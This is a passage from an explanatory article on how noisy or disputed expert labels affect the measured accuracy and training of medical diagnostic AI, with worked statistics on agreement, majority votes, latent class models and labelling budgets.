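Microsoft's own physicians checked this judge on 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from human doctors. They disagreed with it on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human doctors'. The judge and the system's headline results in this version both relied on o3, so the judge might have favoured answers from its own model, but the physicians' check showed no sign of that. Grading mistakes were far too rare to explain the large gap between MAI-DxO and the human doctors.

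Five disagreements in 112 is 4.5%, compared with 22.5% in HealthBench. It is much easier to decide whether two names refer to the same disease than whether advice is good enough.

This clarity comes partly from the choice of cases. Nori and colleagues used consecutive cases from the journal, so they could not pick those that suited their system. But the journal had already selected cases that were instructive and had a final diagnosis. Patients whose symptoms fade without explanation, or whose doctors never agree, rarely suit such a series. The cases also don't measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in a healthy person. MAI-DxO did almost as well on the emergency cases, which partly answers this objection because it suggests that the system's skill is not limited to rare diseases.

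The simulated patients' test results were also more consistent than those of real patients. If someone ordered a test that was not in the published case, the Gatekeeper generated a result that fit the rest of the file. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged only eight as possible problems. But a result generated to fit the case is unlikely to point to the wrong disease, as real results sometimes do.

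Real patients can mislead a doctor too. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) generated cases in which patients used everyday language and sometimes suggested a wrong diagnosis, such as gum disease when they had sinusitis. GPT-5's accuracy was 67.7% on these cases and 73.8% on standard ones, and the other models tested also did worse. The cases were designed to mislead, so the drop may be larger than it would be in a clinic. Zhang and colleagues did not test MAI-DxO or human doctors, who might also do worse.

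In Microsoft's study, MAI-DxO outperformed generalist physicians who worked alone. EconoTimes notes that the study did not include specialist teams. A hospital would normally involve specialists in cases this difficult, so the study does not show that MAI-DxO would outperform a hospital.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will use it and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. These patients will have no published diagnosis to check against, so when MAI-DxO and a physician disagree, the researchers will need further tests or follow-up to find out which was right.

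## How far reader disagreement limits a measured score

A model's score can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other, although many AI researchers believe that rate is a ceiling. In the HealthBench results, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, which these researchers would call the best possible result. They reason that if two radiologists give the same answer for 82% of scans, no model can match either of them more often than that. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in journal papers, university lectures and textbook authors' slides, although an earlier review had listed 20 systems that exceeded the supposed ceiling. A developer who believes in this ceiling may stop improving a model that seems to have reached it, or pay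 experts to label a new dataset while the old one is still useful.

### Scoring against labels that are sometimes wrong

In the simplest case, a patient either has a disease or does not. The label is right with probability r and the model with probability a. Their errors are independent, so a wrong label makes the model neither more nor less likely to be wrong. The model matches the label when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. Therefore

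measured score = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

The table uses labels that are right 90% of the time.

| Model's true accuracy | Model and label both right | Both wrong | Measured score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 80% | 72% | 2% | 74% |

A perfect model scores only 90%, because it disagrees with the 10% of labels that are wrong. The 82% row also describes a second reader who is as accurate as the first, so two readers who are each right 90% of the time agree on only 82% of cases. A model that is right 95% of the time agrees with either reader on 86% of cases. It exceeds the supposed ceiling of 82% because it makes fewer mistakes than another reader would.

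Wrong labels also make models look more alike. The perfect model is 20 percentage points more accurate than the one in the last row but scores only 16 points higher. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2r − 1, so it is half the true gap when 75% of labels are right. Developers need more test cases to tell which model is better.

The effect on sensitivity can be much larger. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people have a disease and the labels are right for 90% of both the sick and the healthy. The labels then mark 140 people as diseased, made up of 45 of the sick and 95 of the 950 healthy. A perfect model flags only the 50 sick people, so it flags 45 of the 140 labelled diseased. Its measured sensitivity is 32%, although its overall score is still 90%.

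Richie and colleagues used simulations to show how a model can learn to agree with people more than those people agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled each case positive or negative partly at random, and were more likely to choose "positive" the higher the case scored on a single measurement. They labelled 1,000 training cases between them, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. A simple model trained on their labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other. The model always chose the more likely label for a case, while each annotator sometimes chose the less likely one.

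The model kept this advantage in many variations, including some in which one annotator was more inclined than the other to say "positive". But it could lose the advantage if the annotators also used information it lacked. This matters in medicine, where the radiologist writing a report may know the patient's history and the model may have only the film. Low agreement is still a warning sign, because the model tended to score lower in the simulations where the annotators agreed less.

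### When the model and the labels share errors

The formula no longer holds if the model repeats the errors in the labels. If 90% of the labels are correct, a model that reproduces all of them, including the wrong ones, scores 100%, although only 90% of its answers are correct. A model that made no errors would score 90% against the same labels.

Models probably learn some of their labellers' particular judgement whenever the same people label the training and test cases. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that judge whether recordings of the brain's electrical activity are normal. On a dataset called TUAB, they exceeded the usual level of agreement between experts. The paper explains that one team had labelled TUAB, and that a model can learn to reproduce a single team's judgement. On a related dataset, where the researchers expected ordinary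 disagreement between experts to matter, the models only approached the top of the published range for expert agreement, 82% to 88%.

A model's true accuracy differs from its measured score by at most the labels' error rate, whether or not the model's errors are independent of the labels' errors. If the labels are right 90% of the time and a model scores 86%, its true accuracy is between 76% and 96%. At 76%, the model has repeated all 10 of the labels' errors per 100 cases and made 14 of its own. At 96%, it has repeated none of them and made 4 of its own. Wrong labels lower the score of a model whose errors are independent of theirs, but not the score of a model that copies them. In both cases, the score can exceed the level of agreement between readers.

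*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats a model's score against combined human labels as a lower bound on its true accuracy. This holds for every model in the table above. It would be a dangerous assumption for a model that has learned the readers' habits, since the copying model scores 10 points above its true accuracy.

In *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023) define peak ground truth as the point at which a closer match with the labels stops meaning a better model. They suggest that it usually lies between the level of agreement between different readers and the level of agreement between one reader's answers and their own earlier answers. In their view, a model that exceeds the higher of these two figures has started to fit errors in the labels.

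Whether this works depends on the type of error. Suppose each reader has fixed habits that other readers don't share. A reader in the example above then agrees with another reader 82% of the time and with their own earlier readings 100% of the time. A perfect model scores 90%, between the two, and a model can score higher only by learning that reader's habits. But if the errors are random slips, readers also agree with themselves only 82% of the time, so a perfect model exceeds both figures without learning anyone's habits. Kofler and colleagues add that errors shared by all the readers would make both agreement figures too high.

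### What a majority vote can fix

If three readers are each right with probability r and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right with probability

r³ + 3r²(1 − r)

The first term covers cases where all three readers are right, and the second covers cases where exactly two are. With r = 0.90, the majority label is right 97.2% of the time. Scoring against the majority label instead of a single reader's raises a perfect model's score from 90% to 97.2%, and raises the score of a model that is right 95% of the time from 86% to 92.5%.

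The benefit is smaller if all the readers get some of the same cases wrong, for example because a tumour is too faint for any of them to see. In the next table, every reader is still right 90% of the time, but some of their errors fall on these shared cases and the rest are independent.

| Cases that every reader gets wrong | Agreement between two readers | Accuracy of a three-reader vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
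| 0% | 82% | 97.2% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% |

The readers in the last row agree most, but their vote is the least accurate and is no better than a single reading. A developer who chose a panel by agreement alone would choose this one. In the middle row, even a very large panel could not be right on more than 95% of cases.

### Reporting scores by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues scored models separately at each level of expert agreement. They assume that if a share p of experts support the majority answer, another expert will match it with probability p. Three radiologists who had not helped to set the CheXpert labels came close to these expected rates. When the panel of five that set the labels split three to two, the three radiologists' average accuracy was 63%, against an expected 60%. When the panel was unanimous, their average accuracy was 95%, against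 an expected 100%.

The next table compares the three radiologists' average result for an enlarged heart with that of Gemini 3, a general-purpose model that Google has since replaced.

| Panel's vote | Images | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three to two | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 66% | 63% |
| Four to one | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 79% | 72% |
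| Unanimous | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 98% | 91% |
| All | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 81% | 75% |

The overall F1 scores were nearly tied, but the model did much worse on the images that the panel found clear. Only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so the F1 of 0.35 could easily change with a few more cases. Accuracy is better evidence. A program that called all 162 hearts normal would have been 96% accurate, with about six errors, while Gemini 3 made about 15, most of them false alarms.

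F1 is also lower when a condition is rare, even if the readers are equally reliable. Elangovan and colleagues' formula gives experts who match 90% of the labels an expected F1 of 0.90 when half of the cases are positive, 0.64 when 10% are, and 0.15 when 1% are. The researchers therefore recommend stating the share of positive cases in each group, the number of cases, and the number of expert opinions per case.

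They also tried the method on about 200,000 mammograms, but the comparison there is less informative because no independent doctor had read the images. Instead, they simulated a doctor by picking at random from the opinions that made up the reference. On unanimous mammograms, the simulated doctor always matches the reference, so its 42-point lead over the AI there doesn't show how a real doctor would have done.

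In a reply to Richie and colleagues, Elangovan and colleagues argue that scores on the most disputed cases can barely distinguish an expert from a coin flip. They say that on 100 such cases, scores from 50% to 70% are all likely, so it is unsurprising if a model beats the experts. This makes sense for a single small test, but Richie and colleagues' model had a clear advantage on average across 100 simulations.

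A model can also have a real advantage in predicting a divided panel. If 60% of radiologists would call an image positive, a panel of five will have a positive majority about 68% of the time. A model that always gives the more popular answer will match the panel's majority that often, while another radiologist will match it only 54% of the time. This advantage in predicting opinion does not make the model any better at identifying who is ill.

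### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Statisticians use latent class models to estimate how often each reader is right when the true diagnoses are unknown. The latent, or hidden, class is whether a patient has the disease. They assume that each reader has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, then look for the values of these, and of the disease's prevalence, that best reproduce the observed pattern of agreement and disagreement.

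A simplified version, which assumes that everyone is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients, shows how this is possible. Let q be the agreement between two readers, and let m₁ and m₂ be the model's agreement with each of them. If all the errors are independent, the model's accuracy a satisfies

(2a − 1)² = (2m₁ − 1)(2m₂ − 1) / (2q − 1)

In the earlier example, the readers agreed with each other on 82% of cases and the model agreed with each of them on 86%. The right-hand side is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64 = 0.81, so 2a − 1 is 0.9 and a is 95%. This is the correct value, and the calculation uses only the agreement rates.

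This method can give badly wrong estimates if the readers share errors. In the middle row of the table on majority votes, the readers agree with each other on 90.5% of cases, and a perfect model would agree with each of them on 90%. From those figures, the method estimates that the readers are right 95% of the time and the model 94%. The readers are actually right 90% of the time and the model 100%, so the method wrongly ranks the readers above the model.

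Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, tested a related method on simulated radiologists who graded 17% of scans wrongly. Counting every difference from a single reviewer as an error typically overestimated this rate by 9.4 percentage points, because the reviewers made mistakes too. Using a majority of three reviewers overestimated it by 2.9 points.

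Their own method first had three reviewers grade the same 300 scans, then used the pattern of agreement to estimate how likely each reader was to be right when a radiologist and a reviewer disagreed. For example, if the radiologist reported no disease and the reviewer reported moderate disease, there was a 60% chance that the reviewer was right, a 34% chance that the radiologist was right and a 6% chance that the disease was severe and both were wrong. In a simulation, applying these probabilities to later reviews gave an error rate only 0.6 percentage points too low. But the simulated radiologists had fixed error rates for each grade of disease, so the test did not include scans that are unusually hard for everyone.

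The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, is cautious about such methods. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that different models can fit the data equally well but give very different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions.

Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimates how often an AI system would agree with a future reader similar to those in the study, rather than estimating the truth. The data covered 1,144 locations in breast cancer images, five readers and a program that detects cell nuclei. The readers had marked the images both with and without suggestions from a different program. The AI agreed with them about 55% of the time in both conditions, but in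 about 20% of the paired readings, a reader agreed with the AI in one condition and disagreed in the other.

Even this more modest quantity was hard to estimate precisely. The estimated agreement without suggestions ranged from 42% to 65%, depending on the assumptions made about the readers and the missing data. The images came from only five patients, so the results may not apply to other patients.

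### Replacing one reader on a panel

Another approach tests whether a model could replace one human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well that annotator and the model agree with the others. If the model does significantly better than at least half of the annotators, after a small allowance for being cheaper, researchers can justify using it.

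That test requires the same people to label every case, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and three human labels for each case, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the replacement raises disagreement by no more than a set margin, which is 10% by default. For example, if the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, the mixed labels need at least 0.56.

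Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%), and in 47% with the best instructions for each model. About 100 cases were often enough for a reliable decision. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then little common judgement for the model to preserve.

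This approach suits labelling tasks where the only right answer is what people think. For diagnosis, it has the same weakness as any measure of agreement, since a model can pass despite sharing the readers' mistakes or may fail because it avoids them.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Discrepant resolution, in which experts review only the cases where the model and the label differ, saves scarce expert time but inflates the score. The FDA shows why with an example of 220 people who each have a new test and an older, imperfect one.

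The two tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. When researchers check the other nine against a reference standard, the new test is right about eight and the older test about one. If they correct those eight labels and leave the rest alone, the new test matches 219 of the 220 labels, or 99.5%.

Checking everyone reveals seven people for whom both tests were wrong, six of whom had the disease. The new test was therefore right about 212 people, or 96.4%, and its sensitivity was 86.3%, compared with the 97.8% that the partly corrected labels would have given.

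Rechecking only the cases where the model and the original label disagree can change a case from "wrong" to "right" but never the reverse, so the score cannot fall. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements by coin flip would also raise the score. When the recheck is always correct, the score exceeds the true accuracy by the share of cases on which the model and the original label were both wrong. The inflation therefore grows with the number of shared errors, which is a particular risk for models trained on labels from the same readers.

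To estimate a model's accuracy, a developer could have experts review every case where the model and the label disagree and a random sample of the cases where they agree, without telling the experts which are which. The errors found in the sample could then be scaled up to all the agreements. Reviewing only the disagreements can show whether the model or the label is right more often when they differ, but it does not give the model's accuracy.

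### Is ground truth a human construction?

These calculations assume that each case has a true answer, which its label may get wrong. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction. People decide which categories to use, who assigns them and what to do with doubtful cases, and different decisions would have produced different labels.

One of their examples is a popular dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its compilers counted mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, so users can no longer tell which ones these were. In another, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was 74% accurate. After they merged the types into five, a new model reached 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on what a Mars mission needs to know.

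Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes a similar argument about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The diagnosis depends partly on whether abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. These cells vary continuously in appearance, so specialists can classify the same cell differently. Gitau thinks neither specialist is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that the profession has never fully written down. A model with 94% accuracy against their labels agrees with that standard 94% of the time, but that doesn't mean it is right about 94% of patients.

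However, researchers can check some labels against later events. People choose how long to follow women after a clear mammogram and whether to count DCIS as cancer, but they do not choose which women return with a lump. Högberg and colleagues are right that different choices would give different labels, but this does not make the choices equally good. Later events can show that a label was wrong, however carefully its categories were defined.

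Högberg and colleagues want developers to record the choices behind their labels, create more than one set of labels for the same task and compare the results, as the researchers did with the knee radiographs. They do not claim that any label is as good as another, and their advice is useful even to someone who rejects their philosophy.

Later events can settle only some medical disputes. Äijö and colleagues note that many types of scan have no equivalent of the biopsy that follows a suspicious mammogram. The argument that ground truth is constructed is most convincing for categories whose boundary is itself a convention, such as a moderately abnormal mole or major depression, and much less convincing for a cancer that has spread.

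### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The FDA's 2007 guidance defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. This can include follow-up, or several tests combined by a fixed rule. If no standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, but should do so independently of the new test's results. Because the medical and regulatory communities decide what counts as the best method, a reference standard can depend on opinion.

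When a study has no reference standard, the FDA says that researchers should call their results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, even though the calculations are the same. They should also publish the full table of matches and mismatches. If this rule applied to every study of diagnostic AI, many published sensitivities would have to be relabeled as positive percent agreement.

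The guidance also recommends against discarding unclear test results. One option is to calculate the scores twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative, much as the knee researchers did with doubtful labels. These recommendations are not binding and cover only tests with yes-or-no results.

The FDA has also published newer guidance specifically for AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, but only as a draft. The FDA lists the final version on the "B-list" of an agenda of planned guidance. Many products fall outside these rules because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency regulates only some healthcare AI as medical devices.

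*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out the minimum that a study of diagnostic AI should report. It has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI and four revised from older ones, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a checklist based on the guideline. According to Olayinka's broader summary of current reporting guidance, researchers should describe the annotators' qualifications, how much the annotators disagreed and which labels are missing, and should test whether the results hold under other assumptions.

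Reporting how consistent the labels are helps readers of a study judge how much a score means, though it does not strengthen a weak reference standard. If a paper reports 90% accuracy against one radiologist's labels without measuring how consistent those labels are, its readers have little basis for interpreting the score.

The European Union's AI Act classifies diagnostic AI as high-risk and calls for high-quality datasets with documented management. Gitau points out that the Act does not define quality for inherently ambiguous labels, and thinks each medical field will need its own standards for them.

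## How disagreement in labels affects training

Wrong labels often do less harm in training than in testing. A model learns which label usually goes with a certain appearance, so a few wrong labels among many similar images may not change its answer. The model can then be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a developer trains a model on scans of 500 diseased and 500 healthy patients. The two groups look clearly different, but a random 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, so 400 of the diseased scans are labeled "diseased" and 100 are labeled "healthy". With enough examples, the model learns to give diseased scans an 80% probability of disease, so it answers "diseased" for all of them. It gives healthy scans a 20% probability, so it answers "healthy" for all of those. Its answers are all correct, although its probabilities are closer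 to 50% than they should be.

Systematic labelling errors do not cancel out. Suppose pathologists label 1,000 skin lesions, of which 600 are clearly benign, 200 clearly malignant and 200 borderline. Half of the borderline lesions are malignant, but the pathologists label all 200 benign. A model trained on these labels learns to classify borderline lesions as benign, so it misses 100 of the 300 malignant lesions. More labels from the same pathologists would make the model more confident without correcting the error.

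| | 20% wrong at random | Every borderline case labelled benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 90% |
| True accuracy of the trained model | 100% | 90% |
| Model's score against labels with the same errors | 80% | 100% |

The pathologists' labels are more accurate but produce a worse model, and the test scores hide this.

Many real errors fall between these extremes. If readers miss a certain kind of faint tumour 60% of the time, most of its labels are wrong and the model will classify it as healthy. But 40% of those images are still labelled as diseased, compared with perhaps 1% of healthy images, so the model gives them a higher probability of disease. The developer can recover these tumours by lowering the threshold for flagging an image. No threshold would separate the borderline skin lesions from clearly benign ones, because the model gives both the same probability.

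*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the first example. With enough data, certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of possible diagnoses. The limit is 50% for two diagnoses and 75% for four. Above this limit, the correct label is no longer the most common one. The proof assumes that every case is equally likely to be mislabeled and that the errors are spread evenly over the wrong diagnoses.

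Training a network on noisy labels can take a very large amount of data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding randomly labelled images to correctly labelled ones. Accuracy exceeded 90% even with 100 random labels for every correct one. But the network needed about 22,000 images to reach 90% with 10 random labels for every correct one, and about 510,000 with 50.

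With less data, a network can memorise individual images along with their wrong labels. In *Automated detection of poor-quality data*, Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained models on about 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. When 30% of the labels in each group were wrong, the model's accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 63.1%, below the 70% accuracy of the training labels. A model that sorted vehicles into four types reached 94.7% accuracy at the same error rate. The wrong labels for each vehicle type were divided among the three other types, whereas all the mislabelled cats were labelled as dogs, and vice versa. Many diagnostic questions, like the cat and dog task, have only two possible answers.

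Dakka and colleagues, who work for a company that sells medical AI, propose removing the images that models repeatedly fail to learn. This raised accuracy on images of cats and dogs from 63.1% to 94.7%. On children's chest radiographs, a radiologist agreed much less with the original labels on images the method had flagged (kappa about 0.05) than on the others (0.65). The method is useful for random errors, but it would keep borderline lesions that are consistently mislabelled, because models learn consistent mistakes easily. It could also remove difficult cases whose labels are correct.

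### Added errors in medical images

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, tested how random label errors affect a network trained to separate normal chest radiographs from abnormal ones. They used 15,783 films from two South Korean hospitals, with labels that a radiologist had checked against CT scans, and samples of the same size from the public datasets ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. They flipped up to 32% of the training labels. On the Korean films, AUC fell by 0.097 with 2% of the labels flipped and by 0.197 with 16%. On the public datasets, AUC did not fall significantly until 32% were flipped.

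The researchers concluded that networks are very sensitive to label errors and that the public datasets seemed robust only because their labels were already poor. Later audits make the second conclusion plausible, though errors in the test labels could also have hidden some of the harm. The extreme sensitivity is more doubtful, because a fall in AUC of almost 0.1 from 2% random errors is surprisingly large and the researchers trained only one network at each error rate. On the Korean films, AUC was lower with 16% of the labels flipped than with 32%, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain some of the differences.

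Some models learn to outline an organ instead of naming a disease. LaBella, Kop and colleagues (2026), in *Importance of the Quality of Annotation*, started with one urologist's outlines of the prostate on 119 MRI scans. On each slice of the 72 training scans, they moved the outline outwards, inwards or not at all, with equal probability. They trained a separate model for each distance from 1 to 10 millimetres and tested them all on 24 scans with unaltered outlines. The table gives Dice scores, which measure how much two outlines overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

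| Distance moved | Two altered outlines of the same prostate | Trained model and the unaltered test outlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0.917 |
| 1 mm | 0.967 | 0.919 |
| 3 mm | 0.885 | 0.911 |
| 5 mm | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| 6 mm | 0.778 | 0.884 |
| 10 mm | 0.654 | 0.856 |

At 10 millimetres, the model matched the urologist's outlines much better than two altered outlines matched each other, because the outward and inward shifts largely cancelled out.

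LaBella and colleagues suggest that variation of up to 5 millimetres is tolerable, because the decline in scores was statistically significant only beyond that distance. But 24 test scans are too few to rule out a small loss, and scores were already drifting down before that point. The researchers also used unaltered outlines to choose the best version of each model, which a developer with only flawed outlines could not do. More importantly, the experiment covered only random errors. A reader who always draws the prostate 3 millimetres too wide would teach the model to do the same.

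### Models trained on different readers

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied real disagreement among 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow. The consultants rated the same 60 patient records on a scale from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record contained six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. The researchers trained one model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.26 and never exceeded 0.48.

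Some of the disagreement came from how the consultants used the scale. One rated 3% of the Glasgow records C, and another rated 37% C. The models trained on their ratings gave a C to 1.4% and 12.5% of the Swiss records, respectively. Each model could reproduce its consultant's own ratings fairly well, so these were consistent habits rather than slips. However, some of the disagreement between models probably came from the small training set, because 60 records are very few for training a model on a five-point scale.

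No later test could show which consultant had rated the Glasgow patients correctly. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection*, had a better reference because they studied early tooth decay in extracted teeth. They could examine these teeth with micro-CT, a very detailed scan that is not feasible in patients. They trained the same kind of model on seven sets of labels for the same radiographs, then scored each model twice, once against micro-CT and once against the kind of label it had trained on.

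| Training labels | Sensitivity against micro-CT | Sensitivity against the model's own kind of label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micro-CT | 29% | 29% |
| Dentists' consensus after discussion | 33% | 44% |
| Weighted combination of three dentists | 23% | 36% |
| Majority vote of three dentists | 21% | 33% |
| First dentist | 17% | 30% |
| Second dentist | 16% | 25% |
| Third dentist | 26% | 40% |

Every model trained on dentists' labels scored higher against dentists' labels than against micro-CT. A developer without micro-CT would have seen only the higher scores.

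In this study, the choice of training labels made no statistically significant difference. The choice may still matter, because sensitivity against micro-CT ranged from 16% to 33% and the 370 test images came from only about 37 teeth. The micro-CT labels did not produce the highest sensitivity. Some of the decay may leave no visible trace on a radiograph, so a model could not learn to detect it from the image even with a correct label.

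### Voting and the Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts every reader equally, so it works best when they are about equally good. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more weight to reliable readers, even when nobody knows the true diagnoses. It is a latent class model, like those that estimate accuracy without a reference standard. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips, describes the steps:

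1. Give each case a provisional label, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each reader's answers with the provisional labels to estimate that reader's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the most likely label for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

For example, suppose the method estimates that 30% of cases are diseased, that Reader A has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and that Readers B and C each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. On one scan, A reports disease while B and C do not. The method compares how likely this pattern is in a diseased patient and in a healthy one:

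diseased: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.046

healthy: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.028

The probability of disease is 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.028), or about 62%. A majority vote would label the scan healthy, but B and C miss so many cases that their agreement is weak evidence.

The Dawid–Skene method needs several labels for many of the cases. With only one label per case, the provisional labels are the readers' own answers, so every reader appears to be perfect. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) solved this by comparing readers with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels. A careful reader should agree with the model more often than a careless one. The paper tested the methods on everyday photographs, each labeled by about nine people. The trained models' F1 was 0.433 with majority votes, 0.447 with Dawid–Skene, 0.451 with the paper's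 own method and 0.512 with the correct labels. Weighting the readers therefore recovered less than a quarter of the F1 lost to label errors.

Like other latent class models, the method can go wrong when readers make the same mistakes. Starting from some expert labels can help if the experts do not make those mistakes too. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this to combine labels from two language models, using 400 human labels to set the starting error rates.

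Another way to weight readers is to leave some out. Sylolypavan and colleagues tested whether their models gave an A to patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and an E to those who died within it. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 of 0.25. Training on the majority vote of only those consultants whose ratings a model could easily reproduce raised F1 to 0.44. But ratings can be easy to reproduce without being accurate, as they would be if a consultant gave every patient the same one. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and a looser rule for matching ratings to outcomes, the advantage was slight. By that rule, models trained on the ratings of the consultants who were easiest to reproduce tended to perform worse.

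### Training on soft labels

Voting and Dawid–Skene are usually ways to choose a single label. A developer can instead train on soft labels. If two of three pathologists call a lesion malignant, training pushes the model's output towards 67% instead of 100%. Training on the three labels separately has the same effect.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on all the labels with training on majority votes. Training on majority votes makes a model overconfident. If 70% of pathologists would call a certain kind of lesion malignant, a panel of nine will have a malignant majority about 90% of the time. A model trained on the panel's votes learns to predict 90%, while one trained on all the labels learns to predict 70%.

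In their theory, extra readers also help more when training uses all the labels, provided that the model correctly describes how people label. Going from one reader to nine then cuts the variance of the learned boundary between the diagnoses to roughly a ninth, compared with a third for majority votes. If the model is wrong about how people label, for example because it ignores some differences between readers, extra readers may help little when training uses all the labels, but they still help when it uses majority votes. The researchers' experiments, on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, mostly favoured using all the labels, which gave better probabilities and fewer classification errors.

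Soft labels are most useful when the cases themselves are ambiguous or when doctors will rely on the model's probabilities. Labels decided by vote are safer when the readers differ in ways the developer cannot describe.

### Spending a labelling budget

A developer who can afford 12,000 labels could label 12,000 cases once or 4,000 cases three times. If each reader is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, the labels in the larger set will be 80% accurate, and the majority-vote labels in the smaller set will be 89.6% accurate.

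For training, labelling more cases once each is often better than labelling fewer cases several times. Khetan and colleagues showed that, with their method and two possible answers, single labels are best if readers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, single labels were also best with much less reliable readers. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared these two ways of using 12,000 labels on language tasks. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, cite it as evidence that single labels are better for fine-tuning language models when the label errors are realistic. They also cite an older study in which repeated labels were better for certain simpler models when the labels were very noisy.

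These results assume that unlabelled cases are plentiful, which is not true of rare diseases. If a hospital has only 4,000 suitable scans, any money left after labelling each one once can only buy second and third opinions. The evidence from medical images is less clear. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) tested both approaches on chest radiographs and other images on which people had drawn boxes around objects or abnormalities. It concluded that repeated labels do not always help much but could be useful when the budget is small.

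When each scan gets only one label, who provides it also matters. If one radiologist labels all 12,000 scans, the model will learn that person's habits. Dividing the scans at random among 20 radiologists costs the same and makes their individual habits act more like random errors.

Another option is to ask for more labels only when the existing ones leave a case uncertain. In a simulation with 15,000 labels, *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) found that this kind of approach could label about 50% more images with accurate labellers and 23% more with less reliable ones.

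A test set used to measure a model's accuracy needs better labels. A perfect model would score 80% on the 12,000 cases with single labels and 89.6% on the 4,000 with better labels. Adding more single-label cases would make the 80% more precise but would not bring it closer to the model's true accuracy of 100%.

Dorner and Hardt proved that labelling more cases once is usually the best way to find out which of two models is better. If one model is truly 5 percentage points more accurate and errors are independent, the measured gap is about 3 points on 12,000 cases labelled once and 4 points on 4,000 cases labelled three times. The smaller set makes the gap about 1.3 times as large but chance variation about 1.7 times as large, so the worse model is more likely to score higher.

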